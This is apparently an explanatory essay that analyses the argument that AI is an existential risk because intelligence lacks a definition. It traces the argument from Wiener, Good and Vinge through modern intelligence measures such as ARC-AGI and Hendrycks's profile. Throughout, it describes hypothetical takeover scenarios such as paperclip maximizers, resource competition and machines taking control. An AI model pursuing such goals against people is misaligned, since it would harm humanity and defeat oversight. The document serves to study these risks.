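# The argument that AI is an existential risk because machine intelligence is unknown

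## What the argument says and where it came from

The argument from unknown intelligence is one of several arguments for treating artificial intelligence (AI) as a threat to humanity as a whole. It starts from ignorance. Nobody has an adequate definition of intelligence, so nobody can predict what sort of mind a machine might turn out to have, or how such a mind would treat people. Some of the possibilities are disastrous, and that is supposed to be enough to make AI an existential issue. Authors mostly use pieces of this reasoning in passing, on the way to some other point, which makes it easy to nod along to and hard to check. Written out in full, it has five steps:

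1. We lack an adequate definition of intelligence.
2. So we cannot predict what form machine intelligence will take.
3. So we cannot say whether it would be hostile, indifferent or cooperative toward humans.
4. A powerful system that was hostile or indifferent could do irreversible harm.
5. So we should treat AI as an existential issue.

Steps 1 and 4 are separate claims that need separate evidence. Step 1 is about the state of a science and step 4 is about what a powerful system could do, so a person could accept either and reject the other. Steps 2, 3 and 5 are inferences, and each relies on an unstated premise. Step 2 assumes that people can predict only what they can define. Step 3 assumes that a machine's attitude to people depends on its form, and that nothing else, such as its training or its situation, would reveal that attitude. Step 5 assumes that a possibility of irreversible harm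 is worth acting on if nobody can rule it out, even if nobody can put a probability on it.

Step 3 is also ambiguous. "We cannot say" might mean only that we are not certain, which is true of most things about the future. Or it might mean that we have no evidence favouring one attitude over another, a much stronger claim that a single piece of relevant evidence would refute.

### Risk, superintelligence and attitudes

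An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The second can happen even if humanity survives. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policy makers from the London think tank Sapience Project, gives the example of a well-meaning machine that concludes that keeping everyone on hallucinogenic drugs is best for them.

People usually take the system in step 4 to be a superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. This definition specifies how well the system performs but not how it works, so someone can use the word and still hold step 1, whatever they think of the formal definitions of intelligence that computer scientists have proposed.

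"Attitude" here means the way a system's conduct takes account of people, and it implies no feelings. Torres (2017) points out in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* that a heat-seeking missile needs no emotions to strike its target. A hostile system aims to harm or defeat people. The usual example is Skynet, the computer in the *Terminator* films that sends killer robots after crowds. An indifferent system gives people's welfare no weight. Bostrom's example is a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips, and which converts first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. It harms people only because they are in the way. A cooperative system acts for joint benefit, out of care or self-interest. For example, a machine that depends on human technicians to keep its power plants running might do medical research for them in return.

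These three attitudes do not cover every dangerous case. Step 4 names only hostility and indifference as dangers, but Eden's drugging machine is trying to help people. Eden classes the machine as indifferent because it is ignorant of what people value. That stretches the word, since the machine does give weight to how people fare but is wrong about it. A defender of the argument would do better to add mistaken benevolence to step 4, which would, if anything, make the step easier to accept.

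### Danger from ignorance and danger from prediction

A better-known argument reaches the same conclusion from nearly the opposite starting point, because its defenders claim to know something about how a superintelligence would behave. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, attributes the danger to competition for resources rather than malice, since a machine may have other uses for the scarce resources people need to live. This argument rests on two general theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals would still share some instrumental ones, such as survival and resources.

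The two arguments conflict. If competition for resources is predictable, then we can say something about how a machine would treat us, and step 3 in its strong form is false. Anyone who wants to use both arguments has to weaken at least one.

Many authors claim both that a superintelligence would be unpredictable and that doom is the default outcome. Torres, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in reply to the sceptic Michael Shermer, warns that a superintelligence with a cognitive architecture unlike ours might behave in ways that people are "fundamentally unable to predict or understand". Torres also compares humanity to an ant colony in the path of a housing development. The builders destroy the ants without hating them, because they are more powerful and want something else, and a superintelligence with even slightly different goals could do the same to us. Torres then agrees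 with Bostrom that the "default outcome" is doom, which is quite a confident forecast and can't be justified if people are fundamentally unable to predict what the machine will do.

Eden's report has the same tension. Eden concludes that the risks of AI come from indifference and that a spontaneous emergence of hostile AIs is "highly implausible". The supporting examples are that people keep pigs in cramped cages because they like bacon, and that they hunted the sea mink to extinction without intending to. Two conclusions later, Eden argues that the difficulty of saying what "artificial intelligence" means undermines our ability to assess its risks. If so, it is hard to see how the way a single species treats pigs and minks could justify ranking indifference so far above malevolence.

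### Where the pieces came from

The idea that machines might take over is older than the argument from ignorance, and it began as a prediction. In 1951, the computer scientist Alan Turing said that machine thinking, once started, would probably soon outstrip human powers, and that at some stage people should expect the machines "to take control" (quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline of early ideas on the subject).

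The part of the argument about ignorance starts with Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) used two old stories to distinguish two kinds of decision-making machine. A machine that cannot learn is like the monkey's paw in W. W. Jacobs's tale, which grants wishes literally, so a father who wishes for money gets it as compensation for his son's death at the factory. Such a machine is dangerous, but people can examine the laws of its action before they trust it. A machine that learns is like the genie in the bottle, and will "in no way be obliged" to decide as we would have done, or in a way we could accept. This is close to step 3 but weaker, because Wiener claims only that nothing guarantees acceptable decisions. He leaves open whether people could predict what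 the machine would decide.

Ten years later, Wiener (1960) gave a working example in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He described checkers programs that reviewed their past games and changed the weights they gave to such things as the number and mobility of the pieces. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, they could beat their programmer with tactics that nobody had foreseen. Wiener accepted that people may in principle be able to understand any machine they build, sooner or later. But he worried that, because a machine works so much faster than its operators, they may understand what it is doing only after the damage is done. For example, a bottle factory set to maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable stock before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier.

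The checkers program also suggests how far the two arguments are compatible. Its programmer could not foresee its moves but, after it had trained enough, had every reason to expect to lose to it. People can predict the result a machine will reach without predicting how it will get there, provided they know its goal. Wiener's advice fits this reading. He wrote that people who start a machine they cannot stop in time had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

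In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), a lecture at IBM, the British statistician I. J. Good described an "explosion" that would follow once a machine was good enough to design a better one. He thought that whether this led to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race would depend "on how the problem is handled by the machines", and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. In his better-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he wrote that such a machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He gave no argument about whether it would be docile.

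Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He was still unsure whether such a machine would be docile, which is awkward for anyone who thinks the uncertainty comes from lacking a definition. A defender could reply that Good defined what the machine can do but never said what intelligence is. That is fair, but it doesn't explain why a definition of intelligence would have settled the question of docility when Good's definition did not.

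The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made the strongest statement of unpredictability in *What is the Singularity?* (1993), an essay better known as *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He argued that the creation of superhuman intelligence is a point beyond which no current model of reality is good enough to make predictions. The image comes from black holes, which have a boundary that outside observers cannot see past. According to ArtsJournal's *When Technology Is Smarter Than We Are*, he thought that what lay on the other side would be as unknowable to us as our civilization is to a goldfish. In this version of the argument, prediction fails because the gap between the minds is so large. Vinge still made one major prediction about the other side, that the human era would be over.

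Torres gives a different reason. An AI with an architecture that natural selection never shaped might baffle people because of the kind of mind it is, even if it were not far more intelligent than they are. The argument from unknown intelligence begins with the missing definition of intelligence, but none of these texts relies much on that except Eden. Eden observes that textbooks have in effect defined AI by whatever problems were hard but solvable at the time of writing, so the meaning shifted each time a machine mastered one, as with chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. IQ tests do not help much, since they miss creative and social ability in people and cannot account for tool use and planning in animals. Eden infers that we do not know which capabilities are coming or when, how likely people are to lose control of them, or under what circumstances, if any, they could become an existential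 risk. This covers steps 1 and 2 and most of step 3. Eden then calls the uncertainty undesirable and asks for more research, which falls well short of step 5.

This ignorance has at least four proposed explanations: the machine is too fast, too far above us, too differently built, or too poorly defined. Refuting one does not refute the others. Even with a perfect definition of intelligence, Wiener's operators would still be too slow. Refuting step 1 would therefore defeat the argument as stated, but not a closely related one.

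### How often people reason this way

*Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025), a study of podcast interviews, gives a rough idea of how common this reasoning is. It looks for the exact point where optimists and pessimists about AI begin to disagree. The study uses long interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many AI researchers and executives. The original version, from December 2025, covers 463 transcripts of episodes up to April 2025. Two language models, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, separately extracted the conclusion of each opinion about AI and the chain of premises behind it, and GPT-4.1 compared and merged their results. The models also labelled every premise as factual, forecast, causal, definitional or moral, and filled in premises the speaker had left unstated. They then paired optimistic chains with pessimistic ones and looked for the earliest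 premise on which the two conflicted.

A September 2026 revision extends the sample to episode 493 and has 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 of them pessimistic. It also catalogues the causal stories that speakers told. One of them, "Alien AI minds evade human understanding", is related to the argument from unknown intelligence. In this story, a superintelligence need not resemble a human mind, and its thinking or goals may lie outside human imagination. People therefore fail to recognize or predict it, which lets it dominate or harm them. Truong and colleagues found five causal chains of this type, from four speakers. That is about one in 23 of the catalogue's 115 pessimistic chains. The story of a misaligned superintelligence that pursues its own goals at humanity's expense accounts for 14 chains from 12 speakers, and the story of a hostile uprising, familiar from films, accounts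 for four chains from four speakers.

These numbers are small and cover only one host's guests, and language models did the sorting, so the exact ranking means little. Still, the argument from prediction seems to be the more popular of the two. The "alien minds" story is only loosely related to the five steps, because it begins with the strangeness of the machine and includes nothing about a missing definition.

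Some of the optimists argued from ignorance too. Two speakers held that doom scenarios rely on unknown mechanisms, and that nobody can validly assign a probability to these scenarios without known mechanisms and past cases. Three others disputed step 4, at least as it applies to indifference. They thought advanced AIs might lose interest in people and leave them alone, or even preserve them.

The two versions of the study give different results for definitions. In the original, 1,072 pairs of speakers' arguments about existential risk contained a real disagreement. A definition was the root of the disagreement in 17% of these pairs, although definitions made up under 4% of the premises. This seemed to support the view that the whole dispute is about what words like "intelligence" mean. In the revision, with 7,477 pairs, definitions are the root about as often as expected from their share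 of the premises. Causal premises, about what leads to what, are the root 11.5 percentage points more often than their share.

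## Attempts to define and measure intelligence

Step 1 of the argument is that we lack an adequate definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007) start from the same complaint in *Universal Intelligence*, admitting that "nobody really knows what intelligence is" before proposing a definition. Whether they or anyone since has succeeded depends on what "adequate" means. A definition might be adequate because it fits ordinary usage, because people can use it to measure things, or because a system's score lets them predict what the system will do. The third sense matters most to the argument, whose next step is that we cannot predict what form machine intelligence will take. But a definition can do well in one sense and badly in another, so all three are worth checking.

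Human intelligence can be measured better than step 1 suggests. Psychologists still argue about what IQ tests measure, but Legg and Hutter point out that a person's scores are stable over time and predict academic success fairly well. IQ does not carry over to machines, however, because it is a position within a population, and the population of machines keeps changing. Some tasks in the tests, such as remembering digits and doing arithmetic, are also trivial for a computer that nobody would call intelligent.

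### A formula for universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and looked for common features. They concluded that intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

To turn this into mathematics, they imagined an agent and an environment taking turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins in each round and the player guesses how many heads will come up, keeping both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one head, but an intelligent player would notice if the coins were biased and switch. One can describe almost any game, puzzle or test in this way. The agent's score is then:

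Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, or more exactly the rule by which it picks its next action, given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect, on average, in that environment.
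- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight because they think an intelligent agent follows Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, a sensible person continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor as a basis for the definition. Even if an agent should guess the simple pattern first, it takes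 a further argument to show that success in simple environments should count for more.

As a toy example of the formula, suppose that only two environments exist, a coin game that takes 2 bits to describe and a maze that takes 4. (Real descriptions would be much longer.) The coin game has a weight of 1/4 and the maze 1/16. The coin player, an agent that collects the full reward of 1 in the coin game and nothing in the maze, scores 1/4 × 1 + 1/16 × 0 = 0.25. The maze runner does the reverse and scores 0.0625. An all-rounder that collects 0.8 in both environments scores 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25. The right-hand column gives the scores with the two description lengths swapped.

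| Agent | Coin game 2 bits, maze 4 bits | Coin game 4 bits, maze 2 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Coin player | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Maze runner | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| All-rounder | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The formula fits the ordinary use of the word "intelligence" quite well. Legg and Hutter work out that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would score very low, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue is useless in the rest. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards would score higher. This agrees with the common feeling that Deep Blue was a marvellous machine but not clever.

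The formula is a weaker basis for prediction. The coin player and the all-rounder have the same score in the left-hand column, though the coin player is helpless in a maze. Strictly speaking, nobody can measure anything with the formula because no program can compute K for every environment, which Legg and Hutter call its main drawback. In practice, people would have to use an approximation.

### The choice of reference machine

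A worse problem with K is that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In the formal definition, the language comes from a "reference machine", an idealized computer that can run any program. On a machine with a short built-in command for mazes, the maze might take 2 bits and the coin game 4. The agents would behave and be rewarded exactly as before, but the maze runner would now count as four times as intelligent as the coin player.

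Legg and Hutter thought this dependence was harmless. Any such machine can run programs written for any other if it first receives a translator, so changing machines adds at most the translator's length to K. They expected the translator to be short for reasonable machines. A few extra bits make little difference when the programs are long, but environments with short programs dominate the sum. K also appears in an exponent in the formula, so a translator of only ten bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024.

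Eight years later, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), co-written by one of the measure's inventors, proved that for any agent, some reference machine gives it a score close to 0. The proof constructs an environment in which the agent's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. It then chooses a reference machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight, so a rival can score close to 1. The proof works even for AIXI, a theoretical agent that by definition gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine.

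A similar construction can make any computable agent appear highly intelligent. The environment behaves normally as long as an agent does what the favoured agent would do, and gives no further reward once it does anything else. With a suitable reference machine, even an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

Leike and Hutter also proved that, when all computable environments count, no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in at least one, because for every agent some environment rewards it and punishes its rival. The measure therefore can't be rescued by ranking one agent above another only when it meets that standard. Such a ranking would work in the toy example, where an agent that beat the coin player at both coins and mazes would outrank it whatever the weights.

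Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective". This is hard to dispute mathematically, but the problem is probably less serious in practice. They call the machines in their proofs unnatural, and Deep Blue would presumably still rank below a simple general learner if the measure used anything like an ordinary programming language. However, there is no principled account of which machines are natural. Leike and Hutter describe a 2010 attempt by Markus Müller to weight machines by how easily they simulate one another, which failed because no stable set of weights exists. Anyone who uses the formula therefore has to choose a machine, and the choice affects which agents count as intelligent.

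### Efficiency at learning new skills

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet, defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Chollet objected to treating it as a measure of performance. A chess program may play well because its designers built in their knowledge of chess, or because it has practised on millions of games, and neither shows that it is good at learning. Under his definition, a system's intelligence depends on the range of tasks it can learn, how far they differ from what it has met before, and how much prior knowledge and experience it needs to learn them. If two systems reach the same level at the same new game, the one that started with less knowledge and practised less is the more intelligent.

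In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, one speaker doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" can be reduced to this efficiency, but accepts that efficiency is one manifestation of it. This seems fair, since people also call someone intelligent for good judgement or deep understanding, however long these took to acquire.

Chollet's definition has had more influence than Legg and Hutter's on how people test AI systems, because he proposed a test to go with it. The test, ARC (now ARC-AGI), consists of visual puzzles in which the solver sees a few examples of a transformation and works out the rule. The puzzles are meant to be easy for people and hard to solve by memorization. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the original test's private tasks scored 97% and 98%. AI models' scores rose from 0% in 2020 to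 only 5% in 2024. Then, in December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Chollet wrote that all intuitions about AI capabilities would need updating, in a comment reproduced by the blogger Willison (2024).

Entrants to Chollet's annual competition took longer to score highly on a harder version, ARC-AGI-2. The best entry of 2025 scored 24%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that, in the results of 4 December 2026, four teams passed 85% and the best reached 91.25%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2, which did not have to run on the competition's limited hardware, had already reached 95.8% in November, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

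ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. Players have to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions they need compared with people who are also seeing the game for the first time. Models did terribly at first. *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, a blog post ddxgz wrote in the months after the launch, gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model, at its highest setting, needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to continue to separate people from machines, which it did for about six months.

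People can measure something with Chollet's definition, but it is less clear what. Astra scored 99.9% in a set-up that preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next. In the standard set-up, where the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, its best score was 62.7%. In July, OpenAI had already reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that similar changes had tripled GPT-5.6's score. Either set-up is defensible, depending on whether "the system" means the model alone or the model with its memory, and ARC Prize now publishes both figures.

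A measure of efficiency also has to specify which resource is counted. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, lists data, time, computing and risk, then reduces them all to the number of actions, a decision it describes as "opinionated". Astra is more efficient than people when measured by actions, but far less efficient when measured by money. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 and covered only part of the benchmark's 135 games, so it cost at least $139 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that systems with similar accuracy on ARC tests can differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency. Choosing which resource to count is similar to choosing a reference machine, except that here all the alternatives are natural.

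Leaderboard scores also depart from Chollet's definition by including the knowledge that designers build in, which he wanted to discount. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system, built around an open model and run on modest hardware, that scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3. Frieder attributes this to many complementary choices, such as having separate agents write candidate programs and another one revise their answers, so the scores surely reflect some of his own intelligence.

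The tests have a poor record as predictors. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3 before the change of settings. OpenAI reports that the model had also solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, which would be surprising if the second score were a guide to its general ability. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and a smaller model, Inkling 2 Small, are only about two points apart on ARC-AGI-2 but scored 72.44% and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, though differences in set-up may explain part of the gap. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions, warns that Chollet's approach may end up measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle, and these results somewhat support that concern.

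### A profile of human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes a more traditional approach, defining artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, Hendrycks and colleagues borrowed from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides general intelligence into broad abilities. Psychologists derived the theory from a century of statistical work on human test results. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten abilities, each worth ten percentage points, and the tasks range from calculus to picking the angriest of several voices.

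| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

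As of late 2026, these figures are out of date. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2, and the ARC puzzles, which the paper cites as an example of reasoning that AI had yet to master, are now nearly solved. The pattern of scores is more instructive than the totals. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, a combination that would be bizarre in a person.

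A single score captures this unevenness poorly. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that can't retain anything between sessions should get credit towards general intelligence just because it is fast. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that averaging lets excellence in one area hide a complete absence of ability in another. Multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them would give GPT-5 a total of zero. Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this. They describe a system that scores 90% overall but zero for long-term memory as having a form of amnesia, recommend publishing the whole profile of scores, and accept that other weights would be reasonable.

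Their definition is probably the best of the three for predicting what a machine can do, if it is read as a profile. Someone who looked at GPT-5's score for memory storage could have predicted that it would forget last week's conversation unless it was given notes. This prediction applies only to the model by itself, since developers work around such gaps with long inputs and search tools.

The definition also fits ordinary usage well, because most people have human abilities in mind when they talk about intelligence. This is a limitation for the argument from unknown intelligence, because the tests do not measure abilities that people lack, whereas Legg and Hutter deliberately allowed for them. A defender of step 1 who worries about alien minds can fairly reply that a definition based on human abilities does not describe such minds.

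### Whether human-level AI already exists

People do not agree on whether any machine has general intelligence, though they should be able to if they had an agreed definition of it. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary by Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) published in *Nature* in February 2026, argues that "by reasonable standards" there are now artificial systems that are generally intelligent (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*).

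Chen and colleagues judge machines as we judge each other, by gathering evidence without relying on any single decisive test. Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego summarizes the evidence they look for as three levels. At the lowest level, a system can read, write and hold an adequate conversation. At the expert level, it wins gold medals at olympiads, solves PhD-level problems in several fields, and shows competent creative and practical reasoning. At the superhuman level, it makes revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues think that leading language models have reached the expert level, and that demanding more would be unfair, since very few people make revolutionary discoveries either.

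Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, replies that Chen and colleagues rely too heavily on benchmarks, which test particular abilities under controlled conditions. Success on them does not entail general intelligence. In the first months of ARC-AGI-3, for example, models that excelled at expert examinations could not play simple games that ordinary people had managed without instructions. A defender of Chen and colleagues could answer that some models were playing those games better than people by autumn, and that we also judge people on small samples, such as an exam or an interview.

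But the samples are not equally informative. When a person does well in a mathematics exam, we can safely assume that they will remember sitting it. GPT-5's profile shows that such assumptions fail for machines, so Marcus is right that it takes a much wider range of tests to justify the same conclusion. That does not make the conclusion false, and his objection weakens as models pass a wider range of tests.

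The dispute resumed in September. According to *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a blog post from the consultancy Forrester, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang announced "AGI has arrived" after the release of GPT-6 Astra, and Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester criticizes Huang for never defining the term. It also criticizes Marcus, who had helped write a definition as one of Hendrycks's co-authors, for moving the debate to ten requirements from a bet, several of which look more like superintelligence. Much of the dispute is about what should count as AGI, and the people involved could probably agree on much of what Astra can and cannot do.

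### Why the definitions disagree

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) that people lack a common definition of intelligence because their values conflict. "Intelligent", like "healthy", is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. To define intelligence, people therefore have to decide which behaviour is desirable.

Some definitions of AGI involve obvious value judgements. OpenAI's charter refers to highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", so a machine that was very bad at bringing up children might still qualify. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar proposed testing whether an AI can turn $100,000 into $1,000,000 within months. The Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested testing whether it can go into an average American home and make coffee, which a system without a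 body could not do even if it passed the financial test. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also find value judgements in less obvious choices, such as testing individuals rather than groups or insisting that every ability should be measurable.

Their explanation works well for much of the disagreement described above, because counting actions instead of dollars, or giving speed as much weight as mathematics, is a decision about what matters. It works less well for the choice of reference machine. Few people prefer one idealized computer to another on moral or political grounds, and Leike and Hutter lacked a mathematical reason to choose.

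If Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are mostly right, more research will not produce a single definition of intelligence that everyone accepts. This gives step 1 less support than it seems to, because people can disagree about which definition to prefer without lacking definitions. Car buyers disagree about what makes a good car, since some care about speed and others about luggage space, but they can look up both figures. Similarly, someone who knows how a model performs on ARC-AGI-3, on Hendrycks's ten abilities and at running a business knows a lot about the model, whether or not the word "intelligent" applies.

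### Abilities without goals

However, none of those figures would show what the model will try to do with its abilities. In Legg and Hutter's formula, the environment sets the agent's goals by supplying rewards, and the score averages over an enormous range of possible goals. An agent with a high score would be good at pursuing almost any of them.

The formula also assumes that the agent wants the reward. Leike and Hutter point out that the lowest possible score belongs to an agent they call AIXI's twin sister, which tries to minimize its reward. Getting the lowest score is as hard as getting the highest, because the agent has to understand its environments equally well. An agent with its own plans and no interest in the rewards could likewise be extremely capable and still score poorly.

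The other definitions have the same gap. ARC Prize lists "goal-setting" among the abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests, but this means working out what a game's designers count as winning. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that Chollet's definition does not depend on whether a system sets its own goals. Hendrycks and colleagues include some social abilities, such as understanding what other people think and feel, but people use these abilities both to care for others and to swindle them. Their paper also lists several dangerous kinds of AI separately from AGI, including one that can create pandemic pathogens. It notes that some of these may arrive before AGI, so a low AGI score does not guarantee that a system is safe.

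Blili-Hamelin and colleagues use the term "instrumentality thesis" for the underlying assumption that intelligence is a means to whatever ends an agent happens to have. Intelligence in this sense is instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding means to a given goal. They contrast it with a broader conception that includes the ability to work out which goals are worth pursuing. General intelligence, in the sense of the whole range of human cognitive abilities, would also include this ability, since people can reflect on their own goals. Some critics charge that arguments about AI risk shift between the narrow and broad meanings.

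A broad definition of intelligence, one that includes having worthwhile goals, might tell us something about what a highly intelligent machine would want. But to test for intelligence in this sense, people would first have to agree on which goals are worth having, and they disagree about that at least as much as they do about intelligence. The definitions that people can use avoid this problem by leaving out final goals, so making them more precise would not tell us what the machine would want.

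## Whether prediction needs a definition

Step 2 follows from step 1 only if people cannot predict what they cannot define. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject that assumption, largely in passing, in *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, a companion page to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They use "intelligence" as a label for something people have observed but do not yet understand well. Over the last thirty years, humans have won 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry and chimpanzees have won none. Something about human brains accounts for the difference, however philosophers define it.

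Yudkowsky and Soares compare intelligence to fire. People made fire long before they understood combustion, and someone caught in a forest fire burns whether or not they know the chemistry. In the same way, people could build a dangerous machine without a definition of intelligence, and the machine could still kill them.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks AI can't be dangerous until we agree on what intelligence is. But it raises a problem for the argument from unknown intelligence, because people who knew no chemistry could also predict a good deal about fire. They had learned from watching fires that dry wood burns better than wet wood, that wind spreads flames and that water puts them out. Yudkowsky and Soares also make bold predictions without a definition. They expect superintelligent machines to pursue ends nobody asked for and to take the resources people need to survive.

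A defender of step 2 could answer that experience is a guide only to familiar cases. Someone who had seen only wood fires might throw water on burning oil, which spreads the fire, and a superintelligence would be like a fuel that nobody has burned before. This is a serious worry, but the person in this example lacks a theory of how fires burn. A definition of fire, such as "burning that gives off heat and light", would not supply that theory or stop them from throwing the water.

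### Abilities, actions and outcomes

Predicting a machine might mean predicting what it can do, what it will do next, or how things will turn out. A person can be good at one of these and bad at another.

The programmers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could not foresee its moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online reference work, explains that anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making those moves. To build a program that played better than they did, the programmers therefore had to give up predicting its moves. Yet as they grew more confident in its strength, they could also be more confident that it would win.

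Yudkowsky calls this state of mind "Vingean uncertainty", after Vernor Vinge. The article *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates it with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. A weak player faces Deep Blue in a position with 20 legal moves. She has no idea which it will choose, so she gives each move a probability of 5%. RandomBlue picks its moves at random, using her probabilities. Her expectations about the next move are the same for both opponents, but she should expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move that she thought was poor, it has probably found something she missed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

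We can therefore know nothing about a machine's next action and still be nearly certain of the result. This counts against Vinge's own view of superhuman intelligence, and the article explicitly rejects the idea that we can know nothing about minds smarter than ours.

But the weak player's confidence depends on knowing that Deep Blue is trying to win. An equally strong engine might try to lose, as AIXI's twin sister tries to minimize its reward, so someone who knew only that a superhuman engine was about to play could not predict whether it would win or lose. Deep Blue's programmers did not have this problem, because they had written the criterion it used to choose moves.

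Chess is also an easy case, because nothing that happens on the board can hurt anyone. In other settings, how a machine reaches a goal matters as much as the goal itself. In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) points out that infinitely many paths lead to any desirable state of the world, and he thinks the great majority of them are unsafe. For example, people might correctly predict that a machine will cure a disease without predicting what it will do to its test subjects. To foresee the outcome in the sense that matters for step 4, they would also have to foresee the side effects. They would not need to know every action in advance, but they would need some reason to think the machine avoids the harmful ones.

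### What the impossibility proofs rule out

Yampolskiy thinks he can prove that a superintelligence is unpredictable. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could then make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can predict its decisions.

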